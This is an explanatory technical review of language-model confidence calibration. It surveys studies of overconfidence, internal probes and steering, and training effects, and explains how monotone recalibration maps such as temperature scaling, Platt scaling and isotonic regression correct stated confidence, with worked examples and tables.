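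Anthropic's recent models look better calibrated in the few available tests. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. All eight were overconfident on average, by as much as 59.6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with overconfidence of 10.1 points and an ECE of 0.108. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, Claude Fable 5 stated 90% or more on 97 of 123 answers in the easier condition and was right on 95% of those. The published counts imply an ECE of about 0.05 in that condition and about 0.10 when the evidence was buried, though both samples are small. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% or more on almost all its answers.

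Some models err in opposite directions on the same tasks. *AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to estimate their scores on a programming benchmark. These estimates are not probabilities, but making them is a skill related to stating confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores, and Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own by more than 10 percentage points.

Another large gap between stated confidence and accuracy appeared on open problems in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. They removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model's mean stated confidence on the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%)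 in about three weeks of work. Its Brier score was 0.351, while giving 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093.

This test differs from the others because the model chose the problems itself and stated its confidence before attempting each one. Choosing problems with high estimates tends to favor those the model has overestimated, so the gap might be smaller on conjectures someone else selected. The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

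### Comparisons with people

The evidence that people are better calibrated than models is limited. ConfidenceBench tested only one human volunteer, whose ECE of 0.053 was lower than any model's. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, with live trivia matches between 17 human teams and three models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B). Each question was a series of clues that got easier, and a team could interrupt at any point to answer. In a separate survey, people who knew the answer were more than 50% likely to interrupt on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%. The models were also usually more likely than people to interrupt with a wrong answer.

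The models in these matches interrupted whenever their token probability, rather than their stated confidence, passed a threshold the researchers had set in advance. The questions were also designed to be harder for models. The writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked and were told to keep clues that produced confident mistakes. Sung and colleagues measured stated confidence separately and found an ECE of 0.224 for GPT-4o and 0.784 for Mistral-7B. They had no comparable figure for humans because the players never stated their confidence as a number.

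### A few high numbers

Much of the calibration error comes from models repeating a few high values. Wang and colleagues tested three open models that rarely stated less than 50% confidence, and found the same clustering at high values among wrong answers alone. In ConfidenceBench, nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's numbers were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, while Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was right more often when it stated a higher number.

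A model that states only a few confidence values cannot adjust its confidence much to a problem's difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration and compared its results on two sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The confidence a model usually states also depends on the task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to work out which of several answers came from a teenager. GPT-5.6 Sol, which rarely went below 90% in the question-answering test, stated an average confidence of 62.4% on this task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.3%. Within each model, confidence was at most weakly correlated with correctness (−0.02 for GPT-5.6 Sol, −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.12 for Claude Fable 5). This is one unusual task, but it shows that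 a model's average confidence can be less extreme without indicating which of its answers are correct.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change the confidence a model states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, added different notes to a request for confidence on mathematics problems. They chose the notes partly through a pilot test on Qwen2.5-7B. In one note, they told the model to assume it was probably wrong, aiming for a stated confidence of 10–20%. In another, they told it to trust its reasoning, aiming for 80–95%. The problems and the model's ability to solve them were the same in both cases. Prompts may also suggest particular values. The ConfidenceBench prompt defined 25 as a random guess, and models tended to state 25% on unknowable questions even though they guessed right more often than that. Nobody has run that test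 without the definition, so its effect is unknown.

The scale a model uses to state confidence also matters, because a finer scale can improve discrimination while making calibration worse. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B to report confidence in different formats. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.82 for two-decimal probabilities and 0.74 for the words "low", "medium" and "high", so the probabilities separated right from wrong answers better. On general questions unlike the training data, however, the probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.33 compared with 0.24 for the words.

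### Internal signals of accuracy

One explanation for overconfidence is that a model has a good internal estimate of its accuracy, but this estimate has little influence on the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar tested this on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They gave each model one prompt that asked only for an answer and another that asked only how likely it was to solve the problem. At the end of each prompt, before the model wrote anything, they recorded its activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the network computes.

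They then fitted linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the model's activations. One probe predicted how often the model would be right in 50 attempts at a question, and another predicted the confidence it would state. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

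These results are correlations. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the low cosine means that the two signals have little in common. The researchers also compared ten directions for each signal, since a single pair might miss some overlap, and found angles close to those between random sets. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so its success does not prove that the model could have reported the information and failed to.

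Miao and Ungar also ran a causal test. For each question, they took the average activations when the model stated more than 75% and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. Averaging these differences over many questions gave a vector v, which they added to the activations h while the model was writing its confidence:

h′ = h + αv.

Steering along this direction changed stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Llama's mean confidence was 45.3% without steering, 85.8% at α = 0.75 and 18.2% at α = −0.75. The test does not show whether the direction's separation from the accuracy signal makes models overconfident.

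The researchers then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and chose α to bring the stated confidence to that target. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

These improvements are large, but the comparison gives steering an advantage. The steered method learned from problems with known answers, while the ordinary stated confidence was not corrected. A recalibration map fitted to the same problems might have achieved much of the gain. The comparison also omits the probe's own estimate, so we cannot tell whether steering improves on it. Finally, each steered confidence is an average over 50 replies, whereas a user normally sees one.

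Miao and Ungar also report an effect they call "reasoning contamination". When they prompted a model for both a confidence and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. When they prompted for confidence alone, the cosine reached 0.26. This shows that the two prompts produce different internal states, but despite the name, the cause could be something other than reasoning. The combined prompt requested the confidence first, and the researchers recorded the activations before the model had written any reasoning.

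### The effect of training

Another explanation is post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model, which continues text, into an assistant. Miao and Ungar describe assistants as more overconfident than base models, and their figures partly support this. Llama's base model averaged 45.3% confidence on mathematics problems, and its assistant version averaged 87.8% in the steering tests. However, both Mistral versions averaged close to 64%. The comparison is only suggestive because post-training changes many things at once and may also raise accuracy.

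Wang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by applying one kind of post-training, reinforcement learning, to the same model, Qwen3-8B. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. When the reward depended only on correctness, the ECE fell slightly on mathematics, from 0.344 to 0.315, and rose on general questions, from 0.469 to 0.515. Most of this model's overconfidence was therefore present before the training and remained after it. However, Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, and the experiment didn't measure the effect of those earlier stages.

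Adding a penalty for miscalibration helped much more. With Damani and colleagues' joint score as the reward, the ECE fell to 0.145 on mathematics and 0.312 on general questions. Wang and colleagues argue that the remaining error is partly due to the "confidence prior", the distribution of numbers that a model states before this training begins. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually tries. If a model states value i with probability πᵢ and expected reward uᵢ, and its average reward is J, the training signal for that value is

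πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

Suppose the right confidence is 40%, but the model states 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 40% in the other one. Under the Brier score, the signal towards 40% is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each value half the time. This calculation simplifies the training. The actual experiments rescale the rewards within each group of answers, so the size of the effect could differ.

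To test the idea, Wang and colleagues added a stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence. The target was the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solved a question 40% of the time, its right answers got a target of 70% and its wrong answers 20%. They then trained the model on an equal number of examples for each target value, so that it learned to use the whole range. For wrong answers, they trained it only on the stated confidence, so it did not learn to copy the reasoning.

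With this extra stage, the joint score produced an ECE of 0.086 on mathematics and 0.182 on general questions. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions. The stage also improved both measures for four other training methods. This is causal evidence that what a model learns before reinforcement learning affects its later calibration. It is weaker evidence about bunching in particular, because CalibSFT also teaches the model which answers deserve low confidence. Without any reinforcement learning, CalibSFT reduced the ECE on mathematics to 0.142.

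Training of this kind may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data. In other subjects, they tracked how consistently the model chose the same option, so predicted accuracy could stay high even when the model consistently chose the same wrong one.

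## How does a monotone map correct a stated confidence?

A recalibration map g turns each stated confidence c into a corrected one, g(c). In the table of 100 answers, the model was right on 60% of the answers it marked 90%, so a good map would turn 90% into roughly 60%. The model and its answers stay the same. The map needs only the stated confidence as input, so anyone with some labelled answers can fit one, even for a commercial chatbot that returns only text.

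### Fitting and testing a map

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, followed a typical procedure with eleven open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science set, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. They also gave a whole-number confidence, which Shen divided by 100. For each set, Shen fitted the maps on 200 questions and tested them on the rest (1,271 for ARC-Challenge and 617 for TruthfulQA).

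Fitting needs two columns of data, the stated confidence cᵢ of each answer and its label yᵢ, coded 1 or 0 as before. We choose a family of functions and then find the member with the best average proper score, for example the lowest Brier score:

(1/n) Σ (g(cᵢ) − yᵢ)².

A proper score is a good target for fitting the map because, for answers with the same stated confidence, the single output that scores best is their accuracy. ECE is a poor target because a map that outputs 65% for every answer already brings it to zero on the 100 answers.

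The Brier score can also measure how much recalibration helps. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments on classifiers of tabular data and images, none of them language models. It ranks the methods by "post-hoc improvement", the Brier score on test data before recalibration minus the Brier score after it.

A map has to be tested on new questions, because a flexible map fits some of the chance variation in its calibration set. Khan and Misri (2026) measured this effect in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. They used Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, so their results concern option probabilities, not stated numbers. They sorted 1,065 synthetic questions into groups by type and number of options, fitted a map to each group, and averaged the ECE over the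 groups. The most flexible map had an ECE of 0.000 on the questions used to fit it and an average of 0.074 on questions left out of the fit. A map with one parameter per group scored 0.074 on the fitted questions and 0.078 on the others, so it fitted very little noise.

Khan and Misri used cross-fitting to get these figures without discarding any labels. They split the data into five parts, fitted the map on four, and applied it to the fifth. They repeated this for each part, so every answer's confidence was corrected by a map fitted without that answer's label.

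### What monotonicity and continuity add

A monotone map never gives a lower output for a higher input. Anyone who uses one assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so answers marked 90% are right at least as often as answers marked 80%. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. The maps it uses keep the answers in the same order, so they can succeed only if accuracy already tends to rise with confidence.

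The 100 answers seem to break this rule, since the model was right on 65% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence and on 60% of those it gave with 90% confidence. But there are only 20 and 40 such answers, so the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points, and a five-point gap is well within chance. A monotone map treats such reversals as noise, which is sensible when the calibration set is small and the reversal has no obvious cause. If the reversal is real, a monotone map cannot correct it.

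Restricting the map to monotone functions also leaves fewer ways to overfit. Berta and colleagues tried CatBoost, a general-purpose machine learning method, as a recalibration map. It performed better on one of their tabular benchmarks when they forced its output to rise with its input.

In a continuous map, a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. The calibration set in the example has no answers stated at 87%, so a table of row accuracies has no entry for that number, but a continuous map gives it a value close to its neighbours. Continuity also prevents two almost identical stated confidences from getting very different corrections, which would be hard to defend to a user.

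### Temperature scaling

The simplest common map has one parameter, the temperature T:

g(c) = σ(logit(c) / T).

Here logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability. Dividing the log-odds by T is the same as taking the T-th root of the odds. For example, a confidence of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. With T = 3, the corrected odds are the cube root of 9, or about 2.08 to 1, which is a confidence of 67.5%.

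A temperature above 1 moves stated confidences towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. A confidence of 50% stays the same at any temperature, because its odds are 1 to 1 and every root of 1 is 1. With T = 3, a stated 30% rises to 43%. A temperature that lowers inflated confidences above 50% therefore also raises those below 50%, which is the right correction only if they are too low. Temperature scaling can never move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other.

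### Platt scaling and beta calibration

Platt scaling adds a second parameter:

g(c) = σ(a · logit(c) + b).

Temperature scaling is the case in which a = 1/T and b = 0. The new term b multiplies all the odds by e^b. If a = 1/3 and b = −0.5, a stated 90% becomes 55.8% instead of 67.5%, and a stated 50% becomes 37.8%. Platt scaling is therefore a better fit for a model that is overconfident at every level.

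The map is monotone only if the slope a is positive. In all 22 of Shen's combinations of model and question set, the fitted slope was positive without any constraint. However, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, fitted 15 Platt maps to the probability that a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct, and one slope was −0.30, on a set of problems where the model was right 94% of the time. When there are so few errors, a handful of unusual answers can make the slope negative. For stated confidence, Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) avoided this in *DirEAG* by writing the slope as a function that can only be positive.

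Beta calibration gives the two ends of the scale separate slopes:

g(c) = σ(a · ln c − b · ln(1 − c) + k),

where a and b must not be negative if the map is to be monotone. If a = b, this is Platt scaling again. Near 0% the term with a changes fastest, and near 100% the term with b does. If we start from the temperature map with T = 3, where both slopes are 1/3, and raise a alone to 1, the output for a stated 90% moves only from 67.5% to 66.0%. The output for a stated 10% falls from 32.5% to 9.4%.

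The extra freedom suits a model whose low confidences are reliable but whose high ones are inflated. However, language models seldom state a confidence below 50%, so a calibration set usually has little data to estimate the parameter a.

### Why 100% has to be clipped

Models often state 100% confidence, which has an infinite logit, ln(1/0). Temperature scaling and any Platt map with a positive slope leave that logit infinite, so 100% stays at 100%. A single wrong answer stated at 100% then makes the log score infinite for every choice of parameters, and the fit fails. The same happens with a right answer stated at 0%.

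The usual remedy is to clip the numbers before taking the logit, which is the same cap that the log score needed. Xu and colleagues move 0 and 1 slightly inside the interval, and Khan and Misri clip to the range from 0.0001 to 0.9999. The limit also changes the fitted map. Fitting a temperature to the 100 answers by minimising the log score gives T = 3.35 if we clip at 99%, and a stated 100% becomes 80%. If we clip at 99.99%, we get T = 4.1 and a stated 100% becomes 90%. Ten of the 100 answers cause this difference, because the limit sets how extreme their logits are. A report of a fitted temperature should therefore include the limit.

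### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the curve's shape except that it never falls. It finds the non-decreasing function with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set. The standard algorithm, pool adjacent violators, takes only a few steps on the 100 answers.

It first sorts the answers by stated confidence and puts all answers with the same confidence into one block. Each block's value is its accuracy. Here the five blocks have values of 50%, 65%, 60%, 70% and 90%.

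The algorithm then looks for adjacent blocks where the value falls as stated confidence rises. The 80% block has a value of 65%, but the 90% block has a value of only 60%. The algorithm merges them into one block of 60 answers, of which 13 + 24 = 37 are right, for a value of 61.7%. A non-decreasing function cannot give the 90% block a lower value than the 80% block, so it minimizes squared error on these two blocks by giving both their joint accuracy.

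After each merge, the algorithm checks the new block against the one below it. Here 61.7% is above 50%, so it doesn't merge them. If the model had been right on seven of its ten 70% answers instead of five, that block's value would have been 70%, above 61.7%, and the algorithm would have merged all three confidence levels into one block at 44 / 70 = 62.9%. In the actual example no violations remain, and the fitted values for 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 100% are 50%, 61.7%, 61.7%, 70% and 90%.

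Many answers share the same stated confidence, so ties need careful handling. If the algorithm treated the ten answers marked 70% as separate points, and the five wrong ones happened to come first, its input would be five zeros followed by five ones. That sequence is already in order, so the algorithm could assign 0% to some of these answers and 100% to others. Khan and Misri's code prevents this by pooling tied values first.

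Isotonic regression uses only the order of the inputs, so they don't need clipping. It can still return an extreme value: if all ten answers marked 100% had been right, their corrected confidence would have stayed at 100%. Even less extreme values can be unreliable when they come from small blocks at the ends of the scale. With nine of ten answers right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to more than 99%.

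### Continuous versions

Isotonic regression produces a step function. In Khan and Misri's implementation, each block covers every confidence up to its highest member, so 95% becomes 70% while 96% becomes 90%. Nothing in the data supports a 20-point jump there. The step function also maps 80% and 90% to the same value, although the difference between them may have been meaningful.

Centred isotonic regression, one of the methods that Berta and colleagues tested, keeps the block values but places each one at the average stated confidence of its block and joins these points with straight lines. The merged block has an average stated confidence of 86.7%, so the points are (70%, 50%), (86.7%, 61.7%), (95%, 70%) and (100%, 90%). A stated 80% becomes 57%, 90% becomes 65% and 96% becomes 74%. The map now rises everywhere between 70% and 100%. There are no data below 70%, and the simplest choice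 there is to keep the output at 50%.

Smooth isotonic regression uses curves instead of the straight lines, so the map has no corners. It limits the slope at each point to keep the curve monotone, because an ordinary cubic curve through the points could overshoot one of them and dip on the way to the next.

Splines take a different route to a smooth map. A spline consists of short cubic pieces that join without a visible seam, and the fit minimises a score plus a penalty for bending:

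score on the calibration set + λ ∫ (g″(c))² dc.

A large λ forces the curve towards a straight line, and a small one lets it follow the data closely. The penalty reduces wiggles but does not guarantee that the curve never falls. A monotone spline does guarantee this, because it makes g a weighted sum of rising curves with no negative weights.

The table below compares four maps on the 100 answers. The temperature and Platt maps minimise the log score after clipping at 99%, and the fitted Platt parameters are a = 0.43 and b = −0.33.

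| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Centred isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 56.3% | 50.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 65% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 61.7% | 57.0% |
| 90% | 60% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| 95% | 70% | 70.7% | 71.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 100% | 90% | 79.8% | 83.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Brier score | | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.220 |

The stated confidences had a Brier score of 0.2755, so any of these maps removes most of the avoidable error. Isotonic regression was bound to score slightly better than the other three here, because it has the lowest Brier score of any monotone map on the data used to fit it.

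### Evidence on the choice of map

Platt scaling and isotonic regression correct stated confidence about equally well, and both are more flexible and much more effective than temperature scaling. Averaged over Shen's 22 combinations of model and question set, the ECE on test questions was 0.343 for the stated numbers, 0.122 after temperature scaling, 0.055 after Platt scaling and 0.051 after isotonic regression. Temperature scaling did worst with small models that were usually wrong but stated high confidence. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports a similar pattern for confidence in code edits. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a simple binning method gave nearly equal errors, and temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

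A map can also make calibration slightly worse when the stated confidence was already well calibrated. Shen's best-calibrated case was Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions, with an ECE of 0.023. Platt scaling raised it to 0.033 and isotonic regression to 0.028. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of three models on seven datasets, with each model's chance of solving the question as the target rather than the correctness of one particular answer. The average ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.04. It rose in two of the 21 cases, both of which had an original ECE below 0.015.

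ECE can make isotonic regression look better than it is. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, compared it with Platt scaling on the stated confidence for 1,953 responses. The ECE was 0.299 before recalibration, 0.034 after Platt scaling and 0.009 after isotonic regression, but the Brier scores for the two methods were nearly the same, at 0.232 and 0.231 respectively. On that many responses, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated constant confidence an ECE of about 0.009, so we would expect a higher ECE from a map with several distinct outputs.

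Berta and colleagues found the same discrepancy on a larger scale. Maps that sort predictions into bins ranked well on binned ECE but poorly on the Brier score. A binned map returns a few values, each equal to the accuracy of one bin, and binned ECE tests for nearly the same match between confidence and accuracy. The map also discards any useful differences between predictions in the same bin, and only the Brier score penalizes that loss.

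In the experiments with two classes, three smooth maps had the best Brier scores on average: Platt scaling, beta calibration and quadratic scaling. Quadratic scaling adds a squared logit to the Platt formula, so it is not always monotone. A smoothing spline came fourth. Centred isotonic regression did better than the ordinary isotonic staircase. Platt scaling did well only when it used the logit, and a version that used the probability directly sometimes made the predictions worse.

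These results come from classifiers whose probabilities can take almost any value. Stated confidence takes few values, and if all of them occur in the calibration set, the map's shape between those values doesn't matter. Smooth maps should therefore have a smaller advantage on stated confidence. Platt scaling, which is smooth, still has the advantage of keeping distinct values separate, which gives a user more places to set a threshold. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence values to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, while Platt scaling kept them all.

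Recalibration can greatly reduce a model's calibration error and still leave its stated confidence of little use. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of five models on the factual questions of SimpleQA. The ECE of GPT-4o-mini fell from 88.6% to 3.6%, and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 68.1% to 1.5%. They also scored how well the confidence guides a user in deciding when to rely on an answer, with 0 the score for always declining to answer. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from −3.86 to 0.001. Its corrected confidence no longer led users into serious mistakes, but it was hardly more useful than always declining to answer, because the model was right on only about 9% of the questions and the map had learned to return low values.

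*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found a comparable effect on nine datasets. Platt scaling and beta calibration often cut the calibration error of stated confidence from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but the corrected values nearly all ended up close together. The paper concludes that the maps destroyed the differences between answers, but those differences may have held little information to begin with. When stated confidence is almost unrelated to accuracy, a nearly flat map gets the best proper score, and a steeper one would only make the corrected values look more informative than they are.

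Platt scaling with a declared clipping limit is a reasonable default for stated confidence when there is a modest number of labels. Isotonic regression is worth trying when a reliability diagram shows a shape that Platt scaling cannot fit and there are enough labels to trust that shape. Comparing methods takes little effort, because they can all be applied to the same stated confidences. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) does this for Llama 3.3 70B with temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression.

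### How many labelled answers are enough

The number of labelled answers needed to fit the map depends mostly on how large the error in stated confidence is. With 50 labelled answers and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to correct a model that is overconfident by 40 points, but not one that is overconfident by 5. The standard error falls to 3.4 points with 200 answers and 1.5 with 1,000.

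Ma and colleagues tested this on three sets of mathematics word problems, using the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer rather than stated confidence. These probabilities were extremely inflated, but as few as 50 calibration examples substantially improved calibration on every set. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard, a set of problems with large numbers, the ECE was initially 0.622. With the full calibration set, isotonic regression reduced it to 0.064 and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.091.

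The harder set needed fewer examples than the two easier ones. Llama was right on 35% of the GSMHard problems and about 82% of the others, so a random sample of 50 GSMHard problems would contain about 32 mistakes, while 50 from an easier set would contain only about nine. Mistakes made at high confidence reveal overconfidence, and a small sample of easy problems may include hardly any. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing calibration examples that include more errors. That could reduce the number of labels needed, but the model's accuracy would be lower on the sample than on the real questions, so the fit would have to give the extra errors less weight.

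The number of labels needed also depends on how flexible the map is. For Laya's option probabilities, Khan and Misri counted how many labelled items per group each map needed to bring the average error below 65% of its original value. They tested only a few set sizes.

| Map | Labelled items per group |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 20 |
| Histogram binning | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 |

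From about 40 items per group, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling, and with up to 320 it reached an error of 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. Platt scaling is more flexible, so it has more to estimate and does worse with few items, but with enough items it can fit a shape that temperature scaling cannot. Temperature scaling also had an unfair advantage at the smallest sizes because it used the probabilities of all the options, while the other maps used only the highest one. Stated confidence is usually just one number per answer.

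In small groups, the ordinary fitting algorithm for Platt scaling can also send the slope towards infinity if nearly all the inputs are close to 1, or if a threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones almost perfectly. In one of Khan and Misri's groups, the slope reached a magnitude of 79,820, and the average error in that run was 0.139. Limiting the size of each fitting step reduced the error to 0.078.

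Other tests give similar numbers. Hayes and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate whether a language model's response is correct, then applied it to four language models it had never seen. Recalibrating it with 100 labelled responses per model reduced its average ECE from 0.259 to 0.076 with Platt scaling and to 0.058 with isotonic regression. Wu and colleagues, who did use stated confidence, also report that small calibration sets give most of the gain from isotonic regression. One or two hundred labels therefore seem enough to remove severe overconfidence. Nobody has shown that so few can turn a fairly good stated confidence into a very good one, and the standard errors above suggest that they cannot.

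### A map for each model and task

These labels have to come from the model being corrected and from the kind of question it will be asked. Shen's best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on the questions about misconceptions. The first barely changes the stated confidence, while the second turns 90% into 56%. Shen also tested temperatures shared across models and question sets, leaving out the eight cases in which no temperature could work well. A single temperature for everything gave an average ECE of 0.157, one for each question set gave 0.155, and one for each combination of model and question set gave 0.072.

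Ma and colleagues moved their maps between datasets and models without refitting them. An isotonic regression fitted to Llama's token probabilities on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the ECE on the harder GSMHard by 0.209, but one fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. A correction learned on easy problems is too weak for hard ones but still helps, while one learned on hard problems lowers confidence far too much on easy ones. Transfer between models could do more harm, as when the isotonic map for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same problems by 0.458.

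Fitting one map to a mix of different questions can make calibration worse. Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five. When Khan and Misri fitted one temperature to all the questions, the overall expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.073 to 0.173. A separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039.

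### Finer numbers from coarse ones

A map gives the same output to every answer with the same stated confidence, so all 40 answers marked 90% in the example get the same corrected value, however much they differ. This is a real restriction because models state so few different numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked the open model Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used eight different numbers over the whole dataset, and stated exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews.

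Their remedy uses information that the written number leaves out. When a model writes "95", it first assigns a probability to each possible tens digit and then to each possible units digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the written digits with their averages under these probabilities:

confidence in % = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d),

where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose that a model writes "95" after giving the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3. For the units digit, it gives 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2. The average tens digit is 8.7 and the average units digit is 4, so the confidence is 87 + 4 = 91%. Another answer marked 95% might come out at 94%, and a map could then treat the two differently.

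The formula is approximate because the model chose the units digit after writing a 9 and might have chosen differently after an 8. An exact average would need another run of the model for every possible tens digit, but the error is small because the tens digit accounts for most of the result. The formula also assumes a two-digit number with one token per digit, so a stated 100% needs separate treatment.

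Digit weighting raised the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630 on the film reviews and from 11 to 2,227 on a set of product searches. The finer scale gave users more thresholds to choose from. With the written numbers, a user who wanted at least 98% accuracy on the film reviews had to set aside 39.7% of the answers, because the next threshold down gave 97.9%. The weighted numbers reduced that share to 28.1%.

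Averaged over four datasets, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670. A related measure, the average accuracy as a user discards more and more of the least confident answers, rose by 2.3 percentage points. Asking the model four times and averaging its stated numbers gave nearly the same result on that measure but took about four times as much compute. The ECE hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. Weighting the digits spreads the confidences around the numbers the model wrote, which were too high, so the weighted confidences still need a recalibration map. A continuous map would preserve the differences among the hundreds of distinct weighted confidences, while isotonic regression would merge some of them.

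Digit weighting requires token probabilities, and Merdjanovska and colleagues note that several commercial services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, do not return them. Users of those services can recalibrate the confidence the model writes, but they cannot recover the finer-grained confidence behind it without sampling the model repeatedly.

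## What can a monotone map not fix?

A monotone map corrects the confidence a model states, but it cannot rank a right answer above a wrong one that had higher stated confidence. If a model states the same confidence for its right and wrong answers, the map cannot separate them. It also applies the same correction to every kind of question, even when different kinds need different corrections.

### The ranking stays the same

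Suppose a user relies on every answer with a confidence of at least t and checks the others. The share of answers the user relies on is the coverage, and the share of those that are wrong is the error rate. If g is strictly monotone, then

g(c) ≥ g(t) exactly when c ≥ t,

so a threshold of g(t) on the corrected numbers selects the same answers as a threshold of t on the original ones. Every threshold on the corrected scale likewise selects a set that some threshold on the original scale would select. Coverage and error rate depend only on which answers the user relies on, so the map leaves every available combination of the two unchanged. It also leaves the AUROC unchanged, since that depends only on the order of the numbers.

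The table shows this for the 100 answers and their fitted Platt map.

| Lowest stated confidence relied on | Same threshold after Platt scaling | Answers relied on | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.7% | 10 | 10.0% |
| 95% | 71.7% | 30 | 23.3% |
| 90% | 64.8% | 70 | 32.9% |
| 80% | 56.5% | 90 | 33.3% |
| 70% | 50.8% | 100 | 35.0% |

A user who wants an error rate below 20% can rely on only ten answers, with or without Platt scaling. But Platt scaling makes a threshold easier to choose. A user who wants each answer to have at least a 70% chance of being right can set the threshold at 70%, instead of finding out by trial and error that it should be 95% on the model's own scale.

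Isotonic regression is monotone, but not strictly. On these answers it gives the 80% and 90% rows the same value, so the user can no longer set a threshold to rely on exactly 70 answers. The AUROC rises slightly, from 0.592 to 0.601, because the two merged rows were in the wrong order. In Shen's tests, this kind of merging removed about three quarters of the possible thresholds.

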